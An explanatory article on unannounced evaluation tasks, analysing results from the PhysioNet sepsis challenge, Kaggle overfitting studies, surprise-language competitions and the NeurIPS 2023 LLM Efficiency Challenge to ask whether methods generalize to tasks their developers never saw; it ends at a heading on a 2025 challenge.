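# Unannounced evaluation tasks as a test of whether safety methods generalize

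## What an unannounced task measures that a known test does not

An unannounced evaluation task is a test for a machine-learning method whose developers learn what it involves only after they can no longer change the method. In most machine-learning tests, developers know in advance which benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) they will face, usually have examples of it, and adjust the method until the score stops rising. Researchers have long asked how well scores obtained this way carry over to other problems.

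Unannounced tasks are especially important for testing methods meant to make AI systems safe. A company may train a language model to refuse to help with crimes, or to admit when it has broken an instruction, and then show that it behaves well on published test cases. But the people who rely on the model mostly care how it behaves in situations that nobody wrote down in advance. If the training works only on the kind of case its designers had in mind, a published test made up of such cases will not reveal that limitation.

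Developers usually test a method on a *known held-out set*, a group of examples kept out of training so that a system that has merely memorized its training examples does badly. They still know the kind and form of these examples. Someone who builds a spam filter and sets aside a thousand emails knows that the test will consist of emails from the same inboxes, labeled "spam" or "not spam".

An *unannounced task* takes that knowledge away too. The developers must first *freeze* the method, fixing the code, the weights (the numbers a model has learned), the data and the settings so that nothing can change in response to the test. Before freezing, they work on *development tasks*, which they may inspect and tune on freely. The builder of the spam filter might hand over a frozen learning program and only then find out that it has to sort insurance claims. If the program fails there after years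 of rising scores on email, its builder may have *overfitted to the benchmark*, which means raising the score on the known test without improving the ability it was meant to measure.

A secret task is not necessarily unannounced, because developers can still know what kind of problem it contains. If they can submit repeatedly, their scores also gradually reveal information about the test. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this leak for private test sets that developers never see.

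### New examples, new sources, new tasks

Tests differ in how far they depart from the data and task that a method's developers worked with. The smallest change is to new examples from the same source, such as more emails from the same inboxes. A larger change is to a new source of data for the same task, such as emails from a company whose staff write in another style. A change to a new task, as with the insurance claims, is larger still. Researchers call a test *out-of-distribution* when its examples differ in kind from the training data. The term covers both new sources and new tasks, and it applies whether or not the developers knew the change was coming.

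A medical competition shows how much can go wrong when only the source of the data changes. In 2019, the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, an annual contest in analysing clinical data, asked entrants to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, six hours before doctors would recognize it. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organizers published the records of 40,336 patients from two hospital systems, Beth Israel Deaconess (A) and Emory (B). They held back the records of other patients from A and B, and all records from a third system (C), which they did not name. Entrants knew the task, the 40 clinical variables and the scoring rule, and they submitted working code that the organizers ran once on the full hidden data.

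The scoring rule rewards early warnings and takes points off for missed cases and false alarms. A perfect program gets 1. A program that never predicts sepsis gets 0, so by this rule a negative score is worse than having no program at all. Reyna and Clifford (2020), in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, give the results of the five best official entries:

| Final place | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C (completely hidden) |
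|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.434 | -0.123 |
| 2 | 0.409 | 0.396 | -0.042 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.395 | -0.146 |
| 4 | 0.420 | 0.401 | -0.156 |
| 5 | 0.401 | 0.407 | -0.094 |

All five fell below zero on C. The entrants' ranking on A also did not carry over to C. A *rank correlation* measures how similarly two tests rank the same entrants, on a scale from -1 to 1. It was 0.949 between A and B, which is close to perfect agreement, but -0.033 between A and C, so doing well on A did not help predict who would do well on C.

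Part of the reason is what the programs had learned. Hospitals measure many blood values only when a doctor orders the test, so a program can learn from the mere presence of a value that somebody was already worried. Clifford (2020), in *The Future AI in Healthcare*, lists this among the field's common mistakes, because it captures the habits of clinicians rather than the state of the patient. Those habits differ between hospitals, and Reyna, Josef and colleagues report that programs relying on them did particularly badly on data from the hidden hospital.

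However, Reyna and colleagues also computed the AUROC, a standard statistic for how well a program ranks cases by risk, regardless of its alarm threshold. The rank correlation between the programs' AUROCs at A and C was 0.938, so the programs that ranked patients better at A mostly did so at C as well. It is plausible that the ability to rank patients generalized to C but the alarm thresholds, which the teams had tuned on patients from A and B, did not. That would still be a failure, because a ward needs alarms at the right moment, but a much narrower one than the negative scores suggest.

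### What the developers have not seen

The PhysioNet entrants had no data from hospital C, but they knew they would be predicting sepsis from those same 40 variables, and they could design for that. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, defines *system-centric generalization* as a system's ability to handle situations it has not itself encountered. *Developer-aware generalization* is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. Chollet adds that the first definition becomes the second if the developer counts as part of the system.

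The developer's knowledge counts too, because it can get into a system without passing through the training data. In the 1960s Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Evans knew what the puzzles looked like, worked out the abstract form of the solution and put it into code. Chollet argues that in cases like this the developers, not the machine, solve the test problems.

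An out-of-distribution test that the developers know about therefore meets only the system-centric standard. Suppose a team trains an image classifier on clear photographs and knows that the test will consist of foggy ones. The team keeps fog out of the training data, as the rules require, but picks the architecture, image processing and settings that seem most likely to cope with it. The classifier has never seen fog, although its developers have prepared for it. A good score would be useful to anyone who expects fog, but it would be weak evidence of how well the classifier handles snow.

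Adding more tasks does not cure this. Chollet's complaint about GLUE and SuperGLUE, two well-known collections of language tasks, is that developers know every task in them beforehand and can practise for each. Video-game tests that generate fresh levels have a similar limit in his account, since the new levels come from a known generator and the task stays the same. What he asks for is what psychologists assume when they give an intelligence test: that nobody has rehearsed the items, where for a machine "nobody" has to include its makers. (He built a set of abstract puzzles along these lines, the basis of the later ARC competitions.)

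With language models, the other half of the definition has become the harder one to satisfy. Their training text is so large that it can include tasks the developers have never seen. The presence of test material, or close copies of it, in the training data is called *contamination*, and when it occurs, keeping a task from the developers is of little help. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) reports that every major language model tested had detailed knowledge of standard test sets from Kaggle, the largest platform for machine-learning competitions.

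### The bias from picking the best variant

Developers can fit a method to a test without looking at any of its items, by trying several variants and keeping the one that scores best.

Take 20 variants of a method, all equally good, each with a true success rate of 70%. The test is finite, so each measured score misses the truth by some random amount, with a standard deviation of 3 points (roughly what a test of 230 questions would give). The scores scatter around 70, and the team reports the highest. To find out how high that is on average, let F(v) be the chance that one score falls below v, and f(v) the matching density. The chance that all n scores fall below v is F(v) to the power n if the errors are independent, and it follows that the average maximum is

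E[max] = ∫ v · n · F(v)^(n−1) · f(v) dv.

The expected maximum of 20 draws from a normal distribution is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the best variant looks about 5.6 points better than it is. The team reports 75.6% in good faith, but the next fresh test gives 70%.

This *selection effect* occurs wherever people choose by noisy estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied it in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They put the bias at 0.85 standard deviations for 3 equal options and 1.54 for 10, figures that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2 for 30. The bias therefore grows slowly with the number of options. A team that goes from 20 variants to 100 raises its bias from 5.6 points to about 7.5.

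The 5.6 points are close to a worst case. If some variants really are better, the highest score more often belongs to one of them. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options, spacing the true values one standard deviation apart cuts the bias from 0.85 to 0.22. Testing variants on the same questions also reduces the bias, because they share much of their error. An unusually hard batch of questions, for example, lowers all their scores. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the 5.6 points fall to 2.8. A longer test helps too. On 10,000 questions, the random error is under half a point, and picking the best of 20 variants adds less than one point.

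When a frozen method is scored once on an unannounced task, the score has no selection bias, because nobody used that score to choose the method. A little of the bias returns if 50 teams each submit a frozen method and everyone then quotes the winner's result.

### Evidence that known tests can hold up

Thousands of researchers have tuned on the same few famous machine learning benchmarks for years, each learning from the others' scores, which is a reason to doubt that these benchmarks are still useful. Blum and Hardt addressed this concern in *The Ladder* (2015), citing many complaints on Kaggle's forums about public scores that dropped when the final results came out. In a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data with close to 2,000 participants, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth, according to *Machine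 Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

Systematic evidence, however, suggests that researchers had not been fitting their models to quirks of the test images they knew. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which the field had competed for almost ten years. They used the same image sources, followed the original labelling instructions and tested a decade's worth of published models. Every model lost accuracy, but the ranking hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Such fitting should have made the latest and most heavily tuned models lose the most accuracy, but they lost the least.

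*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, is a second study from largely the same group. It covers 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle shuffles each test set and splits it into a public part, whose score entrants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner at the end. In the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the average gap between the two scores mostly stayed within 2 points and was positive about as often as negative. Even among the top tenth of submissions, where tuning should have inflated public scores the most, the gap in the four biggest contests was about a point or less. Five contests had larger gaps. One had a split that was not properly random, and the others had tiny tests, with as few as 90 public examples or recordings from only seven people. The paper suggests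 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, which is consistent with the selection arithmetic above.

Roelofs and colleagues compared scores and left out changes of rank, because noise alone can reorder entrants who are nearly tied. The Higgs team's fall in rank is therefore compatible with their finding. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports worse results, with large gaps between public and private scores, but half of its examples are the competitions with the largest average gaps, and those cannot show what is typical.

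Both studies used fresh data of the same kind, which is the smallest step in novelty. They are good evidence that reusing a large test set does less harm than the theory allows for, but they do not show whether a method built for photographs of dogs would work at all on X-rays. Sculley and colleagues, who did their work at Kaggle and have an interest in the value of competitions, accept both results and say they were surprised by them. They argue that the results are irrelevant to generative models, because people expect those models to handle problems unlike anything in training, and that evaluators should test them on wholly new tasks even if this makes the evaluations somewhat less reproducible. They seem right about what needs measuring, but it does not follow that scores on known tasks are misleading. Only a comparison of known with unknown tasks could settle that.

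### Overfitted methods or harder tasks

A gap between scores on known and unannounced tasks can have several causes. If a method scores 80% on tasks its developers knew and 60% on tasks they did not, the developers may have overfitted to the known tasks. The hidden tasks may also be harder, or require a skill that the developers never claimed the method had.

Recht and colleagues split the drop in image classifiers' accuracy from an old test to a new one into an adaptivity gap (the old score was too high because people had tuned on it), a distribution gap (the new images differ systematically from the old) and sampling error. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%, but most of the drop depended on how the researchers picked the new images. When they chose pictures that the hired labellers had agreed on about as often as in the original set, models lost 12 points on average. With the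 pictures that drew the most agreement, the same models gained 2 points. All the images were correctly labelled and came from the same pool. A difference in difficulty that the researchers had tried hard to avoid could therefore account for a drop that looks like overfitting and is as large as five years of progress.

The sepsis contest has the same weakness, as its organizers acknowledge. Reyna and Clifford write that nobody can prove hospital C comparable to A and B, and that perhaps no algorithm could have coped there without data from C. A few entries did cope, such as one from a team called ARUL, which scored 0.182 at C, compared with 0.139 and 0.094 at the other two. But those programs were weak overall, and in a field of 88 a few will do well at C by luck. The organizers also found that the programs tended to make the same errors at C, which suggests a shared cause, either the hospital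 or the training data, more than 88 separate cases of over-tuning.

Comparing how entrants rank on the known and hidden tasks helps a little in telling overfitting from added difficulty. If the hidden tasks are just harder, every entrant's score drops and the ranking stays the same, as it did with the photographs. If some developers overfitted more than others, the ranking changes. But it also changes when the hidden tasks require different skills, as a new kind of task nearly always does. A changed ranking is therefore weaker evidence of overfitting the more the hidden tasks differ from what the developers knew.

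A randomized design would separate these explanations. The organizer collects one pool of tasks, announces a random half to the developers, and withholds the other half until every method is frozen. Because the split is random, neither half is harder on average or favors different skills. Apart from chance variation, any gap between the two scores comes from the developers having known one half. The score on the withheld half is a fair estimate of how a method does on tasks from that pool, but not on tasks outside it.

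Withholding single test examples is an established idea. Recht and colleagues say that, ideally, a dataset's makers would split it at random into two tests and hide one for several years. The researchers knew of no such hidden test for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Kaggle hides its private test sets for a few months after randomly separating them from the public ones, so the Kaggle study gives more direct evidence about overfitting than the study by Recht and colleagues.

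Whole tasks are harder to work with because they are few and vary so much. If difficulty differs from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points, ten announced and ten withheld tasks leave a standard error of nearly 7 points on the gap between them, and a method could look badly overfitted by chance. With 50 tasks on each side, the error falls to 3 points. The pool also needs variety, since announcing half of a set of near-duplicates reveals the rest. An organizer with few tasks can also run an older method, whose developers knew none of the tasks, on both halves and subtract its gap. This removes much of the chance variation to the extent that the same tasks are hard for both methods.

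## Surprise languages in speech and language competitions

Language technology is well suited to unannounced tests. An organizer can fix the task, such as translation or search, and keep only the language secret. Grammars and scripts vary so much that if a method depends on some feature of English that its developers haven't noticed, it should fail on at least a few other languages.

### DARPA's surprise language exercise

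In 2003 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested how quickly researchers could build tools for a language they had not prepared for. The participants came from TIDES, its program on finding and translating information in foreign-language text, which had concentrated on English, Chinese and Arabic. They had a ten-day rehearsal in March and a 29-day exercise in June.

Strassel, Maxwell and Cieri (2003) describe the preparations in *Linguistic Resource Creation for Research and Technology Development*. They worked at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which organized the rehearsal, and like the other participants, they did not know which language the sponsors would choose. The choice was limited, however, to languages for which the exercise was feasible. To help the sponsors pick one, the consortium had begun a survey of the 320 most common languages, recording, for example,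 whether each had a written form and whether news text existed online.

On March 5 the sponsors named Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Earlier searches had turned up a Bible and fewer than 10,000 words of news. Within eight hours, eight of the consortium's staff had found 250,000 words of news and four electronic dictionaries. Their best method was to search the web for the Cebuano words for "this" and "that".

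The rehearsal was meant for collecting data, but the teams started building systems anyway. *Desparately* [sic] *Seeking Cebuano* (Oard, Doermann and colleagues, 2003) reports on one group's first 60 hours. The group wanted a search engine that takes English queries and finds Cebuano news stories, and it had designed the English half to assume as little as possible about the other language. A quick test used 50 English questions, each with a known Bible verse as the answer. A perfect score of 1 meant that the right verse always came first. The engine scored 0.14, compared with 0.02 without translation.

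Translating whole texts was harder. Oard and Och (2003), in *Rapid-Response Machine Translation for Unexpected Languages*, trained a translation system on everything the teams had gathered in the ten days. It scored 10.2% on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Leaving the Cebuano untranslated scored 4.6%, because Cebuano texts contain many English words.

The main exercise began with an email that read "Surprise Language is Hindi…. Good luck!", according to the USC Information Sciences Institute's *USC Researchers Build Machine Translation System*. *Surprise Languages*, a short history of such exercises by Oard, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), reports that the fifteen teams thought they were ready, but ten days later none of them had a system that worked on general Hindi text. Almost every Hindi website used its own font, with its own numerical codes for the characters, so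 a program trained on text from one site could not read text from another. The rehearsal could not have revealed this problem because Cebuano uses the Latin alphabet. The teams needed two weeks to solve it, and then built an even broader range of tools than they had for Cebuano.

Probably no one would have thought to include website fonts in a planned test, which is a good argument for surprise. But the exercise was a loose measure of how well a method generalizes, because DARPA let skilled people change any part of their systems once they knew the language. The results therefore reflect the people and their tools together. With few exceptions, Oard and colleagues write, teams built the types of system they were already working on, and these were worse than systems that had been in development longer.

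### SIGMORPHON 2020: 45 known languages and 45 new ones

A later contest, Task 0 of the SIGMORPHON 2020 competition in computational word formation, tested programs on known and unannounced languages side by side. Each program had to produce a word's inflected form from its dictionary form and a grammatical description, such as "hugged" from "hug" and "past tense". Vylomova, White and colleagues, who ran the contest, describe it in *SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0* (2020).

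For about two months, entrants had training and practice data for 45 development languages from five families. About a week before the test, the organizers released the same kinds of data for 45 surprise languages, and entrants could fine-tune their models on them. About half of the surprise languages came from the original five families, and the rest came from ten new ones. The organizers then released test words for all 90 languages. They wanted to see whether systems had overfitted to the development languages. A model designed for languages that add endings to words, for instance, might struggle with a language that uses prefixes.

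Ten teams submitted 22 systems, and the most accurate averaged 91.2% across the 90 languages. Vylomova and colleagues give the mean accuracy of all systems on each family and each branch of Indo-European, but not separate totals for development and surprise languages. The last column here comes from their counts for individual languages.

| Group (number of languages) | First available to entrants | Mean accuracy | Median training examples |
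|---|---|---|---|
| Austronesian (5) | Development | 80.5% | 450 |
| Oto-Manguean (10) | Development | 78.5% | 4,300 |
| Germanic (13) | 10 development, 3 surprise | 79.0% | 17,900 |
| Uralic (16) | 11 development, 5 surprise | 81.5% | 45,100 |
| Niger-Congo (10) | 9 development, 1 surprise | 96.4% | 1,250 |
| Romance (8) | Surprise | 93.4% | 8,800 |
| Indo-Aryan (4) | Surprise | 96.0% | 15,700 |
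| Iranian (3) | Surprise | 89.2% | 4,900 |
| Turkic (9) | Surprise | 93.0% | 5,600 |
| Afro-Asiatic (3) | Surprise | 91.7% | 1,400 |
| Dravidian (2) | Surprise | 82.2% | 2,300 |
| Seven families with one language each | Surprise | 53.8% to 89.4% | 2,600 |

If anything, systems did better on the languages their developers had known about for only a week. The average, weighted by number of languages, is 89% for the groups that contain only surprise languages and 79% for the two families that contain only development languages. The average for all surprise languages is probably somewhat below 89%, because three of the hardest ones (Ludic, Middle Low German and Norwegian Nynorsk) are in the mixed groups, which these averages exclude.

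The organizers did not assign languages to the two halves at random, and the surprise half may have been easier, so the results do not show that the methods generalized perfectly. The surprise languages had a median of 5,073 training examples each, against 3,374 in the other half. They also included eight Romance languages and nine Turkic ones, and in Turkic languages the dictionary form of a verb often indicates which ending it takes.

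The organizers tried to allow for the amount of data with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effects of several factors at once. They found that development languages, and surprise languages from the same families, had lower accuracy on average. But accuracy in these two groups also rose faster with more training data, so both the size and the direction of the gap depend on the size of the dataset. The organizers do not specify whether they used natural logarithms of the dataset sizes or centered them. If they used uncentered natural logarithms, their coefficients put a development language with 5,000 examples about 8 points below a surprise language from a known family and about 8 points above one from a new family. Overfitting to known families would produce a gap like the second one. However, none of the new families contains a development language, so the regression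 cannot show whether those families did worse because they were new or because their grammar was hard.

Measuring an entry against an older method gives a fairer comparison than the raw scores do. The organizers supplied one, a standard neural network that held the record on data from the 2017 contest. The most accurate entry, from a team called CULing, beat it by an average of 1.4 points on the two families with only development languages, and by 1.3 points on the ten new families. (The second figure drops to 0.7 without Zarma, a West African language with only 16 test words.) So CULing's improvements seem to have carried over to new languages about as well as the older method did, though this is only one system and the margins are small.

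### Why some languages scored badly

A low score on a single language can also be mistaken for evidence that methods overfit to the language families they were built for. The worst result in the contest was 53.8% on Evenki, a Siberian language and the only one from its family in the contest. Evenki had 5,413 training examples, about as many as the typical Turkic language, on which systems averaged 93%. Vylomova and colleagues blame mainly the data, which came from recordings of speakers of several dialects, with little attempt to standardize the spelling. A single label for "past tense" covered several different forms, so even a perfect learner would have had to guess which dialect the answer was in.

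Plains Cree, with 65.1%, is a similar case. For almost 30% of its test items, the training data gave a different answer for the same word with the same grammatical description. Such contradictions also occurred outside the surprise languages, and Danish, a development language, had an even higher share of them.

Scarce data also matters, though perhaps less than expected. In *The NYU-CUBoulder Systems for SIGMORPHON 2020 Task 0 and Task 2*, Singer and Kann (2020) report that their four systems scored between 83.9% and 85.5% on languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples, and between 89.7% and 90.2% on the others. This gap of 4 to 6 points is much smaller than the 39-point gap between Evenki and Turkic. High scores can also mislead. Systems averaged 96.4% on Niger-Congo languages even though most had little data, but the organizers suspect that the data sources, many of them books of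 verb tables, favored regular forms.

Unlike most contests, SIGMORPHON had enough languages for its organizers to choose the surprise half at random, preferably within each language family. A fair comparison of the two halves would also need training sets of similar size, equally clean data and a separate score for each half.

### What entrants could change after the reveal

The surprise languages may also show no drop because entrants had a week and labeled examples, so they could repair whatever failed. The clearest case is the team CU7565, which wrote grammars by hand for 25 languages, including some of the surprise languages. Its Zarma grammar got all 16 test words right. Its grammar for O'odham, which is spoken in Arizona and Mexico, got 71.0%, compared with 82.5% for the best entry. When a linguist writes a grammar after learning the name of the language, its score doesn't show how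 well a frozen method would have done on that language.

The organizers of MIA 2022, a contest in answering questions across languages, gave entrants much less to work with. Systems had to search Wikipedia in many languages and reply in the language of the question. Two weeks before the deadline, the organizers revealed two surprise languages, Tagalog and Tamil, and provided 350 test questions in each but no training data (Asai, Longpre and colleagues, 2022, *MIA 2022 Shared Task*). A team from Utah, whose system appears below as mLUKE-FID, added the Tagalog and Tamil Wikipedias to the documents its system could search. All other entrants applied their systems unchanged.

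The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100. Khmer is included for comparison. Entrants knew about it from the start and had practice questions in it, but no training questions.

| System | Tagalog (surprise) | Tamil (surprise) | Khmer (known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texttron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| mLUKE-FID (added Wikipedia) | 21.0 | 20.8 | 2.4 |
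| CMUmQA | 26.4 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| ZusammenQA | 11.1 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Organizers' baseline | 12.8 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

Texttron won the contest overall but scored zero on both surprise languages. Unannounced tasks are meant to catch this sort of failure, which a ranking based only on the known languages would have missed. The other unchanged systems' near-zero scores on Tamil are weaker evidence, because those systems also did badly on Khmer, which had been announced. Asai and colleagues point out that Tamil and Khmer have their own scripts and appear less often in the text used to pretrain language models. On Tagalog, which uses the Latin alphabet, CMUmQA's unchanged system did better than the one the Utah team had adapted.

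The organizers attribute part of the Utah team's lead in Tamil to a small change, the addition of a set of documents. Anyone deploying the system for Tamil speakers would do the same. The test questions favored this step because the organizers had picked questions whose answers had an article in the Tamil or Tagalog Wikipedia. A rule against such changes would have made the test stricter but less like real use.

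The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2019 (ZeroSpeech) had the strictest rule of the three contests. Entrants had to build a speech synthesizer for a language from recordings, without any text. Dunbar, Algayres and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2019* that entrants developed their systems on English and then had to apply the same training procedure to a surprise language. They could adjust settings only on English, unless the procedure itself adjusted them automatically. The surprise language was Indonesian, but the organizers told entrants only that it belonged to the Austronesian family. Enforcement was a weak point because entrants ran their own systems and sent in the output, whereas the organizers of the sepsis contest ran the entrants' code themselves.

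ZeroSpeech measured, among other things, how often a system confused similar sounds, such as "beg" and "bag", where guessing gives an error rate of 50%. The organizers also computed this error rate for MFCCs, a standard numerical description of sound that involves no learning. It was 25.0% on English and 18.2% on Indonesian, the surprise language. For a simple speech recognizer that the organizers had trained on transcribed speech, it fell from 17.2% to 8.5%. Indonesian was therefore much easier by this measure. A system whose error rate was 5 points lower on Indonesian than on English would seem to have generalized very well, even though the rate for MFCCs fell by 6.8 points. Only five of the final submissions beat MFCCs on Indonesian. A reference of this kind is essential when there is only one surprise language, because a difference in difficulty can hide overfitting or be mistaken for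 it.

ZeroSpeech fixed the training procedure, but the system still learned from more than 16 hours of Indonesian speech. The unchanged entries in MIA had no further training, so their scores depended on whether a trained model could already handle Tamil. Similarly, an evaluator of a safety method can put an already trained model into a new situation or apply the training procedure afresh to a new problem, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

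SIGMORPHON's looser rule is useful for measuring how good a system is in practice after a week of work on a new language. To learn what that week contributed, the organizers could have asked each team for two entries, one from a procedure frozen before the languages were revealed and one tuned afterward. The difference between their scores on the surprise languages would show how much of the score depended on the developers knowing which languages they were.

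### What entrants could still anticipate

In all these contests after 2003, entrants knew the task but not the language. A surprise language is therefore more like the unnamed third hospital in the sepsis contest than a new kind of task. SIGMORPHON entrants knew that every language would come in the same format, with the same system of grammatical labels and with labeled examples to train on. They could also guess that some languages would have very little data.

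They prepared accordingly. For any language with fewer than 1,000 training examples, for instance, Singer and Kann first trained their program on 10,000 artificial ones, which it generated by applying prefix and suffix patterns from the real data. This requires no knowledge of any particular language, and it is the kind of general solution the contest was meant to encourage. But it is still a method for inflecting words, and its success on 45 unfamiliar languages is weak evidence about whether the same program could learn to do anything else.

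Organizers can also remove surprises by solving problems for developers in advance. In MATERIAL, a later program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, each new language comes with a "language pack" of training and test data. Oard and colleagues recommend such packs, partly because they let someone fix problems like character encoding beforehand. Developers can then start work on the first day, but the exercise no longer tests whether they could handle character encoding, which held up every team in 2003.

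## Language-model competitions with hidden final tasks

Two later competitions, both for language models, hid the final tasks and not just the language. In both, the organizers compared scores on tasks that entrants could tune for with scores on hidden tasks, and found almost no relationship in most comparisons. They concluded that performance on known tasks is a poor predictor of performance on new ones. That may be true, but the competitions had too few entrants and tasks to establish it.

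### The 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge

The LLM Efficiency Challenge, part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2023, asked entrants to improve an existing language model in 24 hours on a single graphics card. One track used Nvidia's 4090 card and the other its larger A100. Entrants started from a *base model*, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions, and *fine-tuned* it, which means they trained it further on examples they chose. Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues report in *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025) that 182 teams registered and made 225 submissions.

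Entrants could practice on a set of open tasks. Yang and Saroufim, in *LLM efficiency challenge*, list six:

- MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects
- TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions
- BBQ: a test for social bias
- GSM8K: school mathematics
- CNN/DailyMail: news stories to summarize
- BIG-bench: a large mixed collection

The organizers published the closed tasks only after submissions ended. The tasks were ETHICS (moral judgments), MATH (harder mathematics), SAMSum (summarizing chats) and Corr2Cause (deciding whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations).

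Entrants in the LLM Efficiency Challenge had some idea of what the hidden tasks would be, because the official rules listed multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning and "conversational chat tasks". *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing training data to suit both kinds of task. All four closed tasks were also public benchmarks, so contamination is possible.

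For each task, the organizers worked out an entry's mean win rate, which is roughly the share of rival entries it beat. They combined the win rates with a geometric mean (multiply n numbers and take the nth root), so one very low result drags down the whole score. The final score was

final score = 1/3 × open score + 2/3 × closed score.

The correlation between open and closed scores was -0.08 in the 4090 track and 0.18 in the A100 track, and the winning entries did not have the highest open scores. Saroufim and colleagues report that entries often overfitted to the open tasks and did about as well as guessing on some closed ones.

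The 4090 winner, a model called Birbal, came 20th of 57 submissions on the open tasks and first on the hidden ones, according to Jindal, Rajpoot and Parikh (2024), in *Birbal*. Because its developers expected hidden tasks, they limited how much training data they took from sources related to the open ones. About half of their roughly 200,000 examples came from 463 varied tasks in a public collection. Announcing a hidden test can therefore change how people build a model, whatever the test measures.

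The runners-up in the A100 track took almost the opposite approach. *Learnings from Efficiency Challenge*, by Agarwal, Shet and colleagues, describes how the team trained on examples from all the open tasks and sent each question to whichever of their models suited its type. Their entry scored 90% on TruthfulQA, compared with 60% for the base model Mistral-7B and 61% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. On MMLU it scored 64%, the same as the base model. The 30-point gain from training for a known truthfulness test is a reason to distrust such scores. But the team came second in a contest where hidden tasks made up two thirds of the score, so training on the open tasks cannot have ruined the entry's performance on the hidden ones.

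### Possible causes of the weak correlations

Saroufim and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be weak because the entrants overfitted to the open tasks or because the open and closed tasks tested different skills. They argue that in both cases the fine-tuned models failed to generalize. That doesn't follow from the second explanation, because fine-tuning can improve every model on both sets of tasks even if the models rank differently on each set.

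There is also a purely statistical reason to expect weak correlations, which is that the organizers didn't run the closed tasks on everyone. Saroufim and colleagues report that the ten best teams in each track went on to the second round. The ten best on the open tasks have similar open scores, so there is little variation left with which to predict anything. (Height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players for the same reason.)

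If open and closed scores had a correlation of 0.6 across all 57 submissions in the 4090 track, and both followed a bell curve, the expected correlation among the ten with the best open scores would be only 0.32. Jindal and colleagues give a different account, in which 30 submissions reached the closed tasks and the organizers cut the field to ten afterward. Among those 30, before that cut, the expected correlation would be 0.42.

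If each reported correlation comes from ten entries, it is very imprecise. A measured value of 0.18 is then compatible with a true value from about -0.5 to 0.7, and -0.08 with one from about -0.7 to 0.6. Even a fairly strong relationship across the whole field could have produced the published numbers.

The open scores were noisy too. The organizers had more submissions than their hardware could handle, so they used only 600 questions for the six open tasks, or about 100 per task. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of nearly 5 points. A small difference in accuracy can then become a large difference in win rate. In the final results that Jindal and colleagues report, Birbal had 63% on MMLU and the runner-up 69%, but their win rates were 0.42 and 0.87. When Saroufim and colleagues scored the same tasks with different numbers of questions, the results mostly agreed,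 but for a few tasks they differed more than expected.

Some of the low open scores may not reflect the models' abilities. The third-placed entry in the 4090 track scored 0 on both BIG-bench and GSM8K, although its base model, Mistral-7B, got 29% and 33% without any fine-tuning. A formatting error or a time limit seems more likely than a complete loss of ability. The zeros reduced its open score to 0.21, while its closed score was a respectable 0.47. An entry like this weakens the correlation between open and closed scores even if it didn't overfit to the open tasks.

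### Comparing the winner with its base model

Comparing a model with its own base model on both sets of tasks is a more direct check of whether fine-tuning generalized. Jindal and colleagues report this comparison for Birbal and for a version trained on 700,000 examples, which the organizers eliminated after the open stage. The scores below are percentages. The ETHICS row averages the test's five parts, and the SAMSum row shows overlap with a human summary.

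| Task | Status | Mistral-7B (base) | Birbal (winner) | 700,000-example version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Open | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| TruthfulQA | Open | 56 | 59 | 46 |
| BIG-bench | Open | 29 | 33 | 37 |
| GSM8K | Open | 33 | 44 | 56 |
| BBQ | Open | 80 | 74 | 64 |
| Corr2Cause | Closed | 46 | 61 | 56 |
| MATH | Closed | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| ETHICS | Closed | 63 | 67 | 65 |
| SAMSum | Closed | 14 | 13 | 16 |

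Birbal gained about 2 points on average on the open tasks and 7 on the closed ones. Since it won partly because of its closed scores, the 7 points probably overstate the benefit of fine-tuning somewhat. The eliminated version, which nobody selected for its closed scores, is a fairer case. It gained less than 1 point on the open tasks and about 6 on the closed ones. For this team, at least, fine-tuning helped more on the closed tasks, which the team hadn't seen. But the team had set out to do well on hidden tasks, and a quarter of Birbal's training examples were mathematics problems, which would have helped with MATH. Other entrants may have done much worse.

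A chance-level score is evidence of overfitting only if the base model did better. Corr2Cause has yes-or-no answers, so guessing gets about half of them right. The second- and third-placed entries in the 4090 track scored 47% and 50%. The third-placed entry was built on Mistral-7B, which scored 46% without tuning, so the entry's score is not a sign of lost ability. The second-placed entry used a different base model, Qwen-14B, so this comparison doesn't apply to it.

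### Industrial agents in the CODS 2025 challenge

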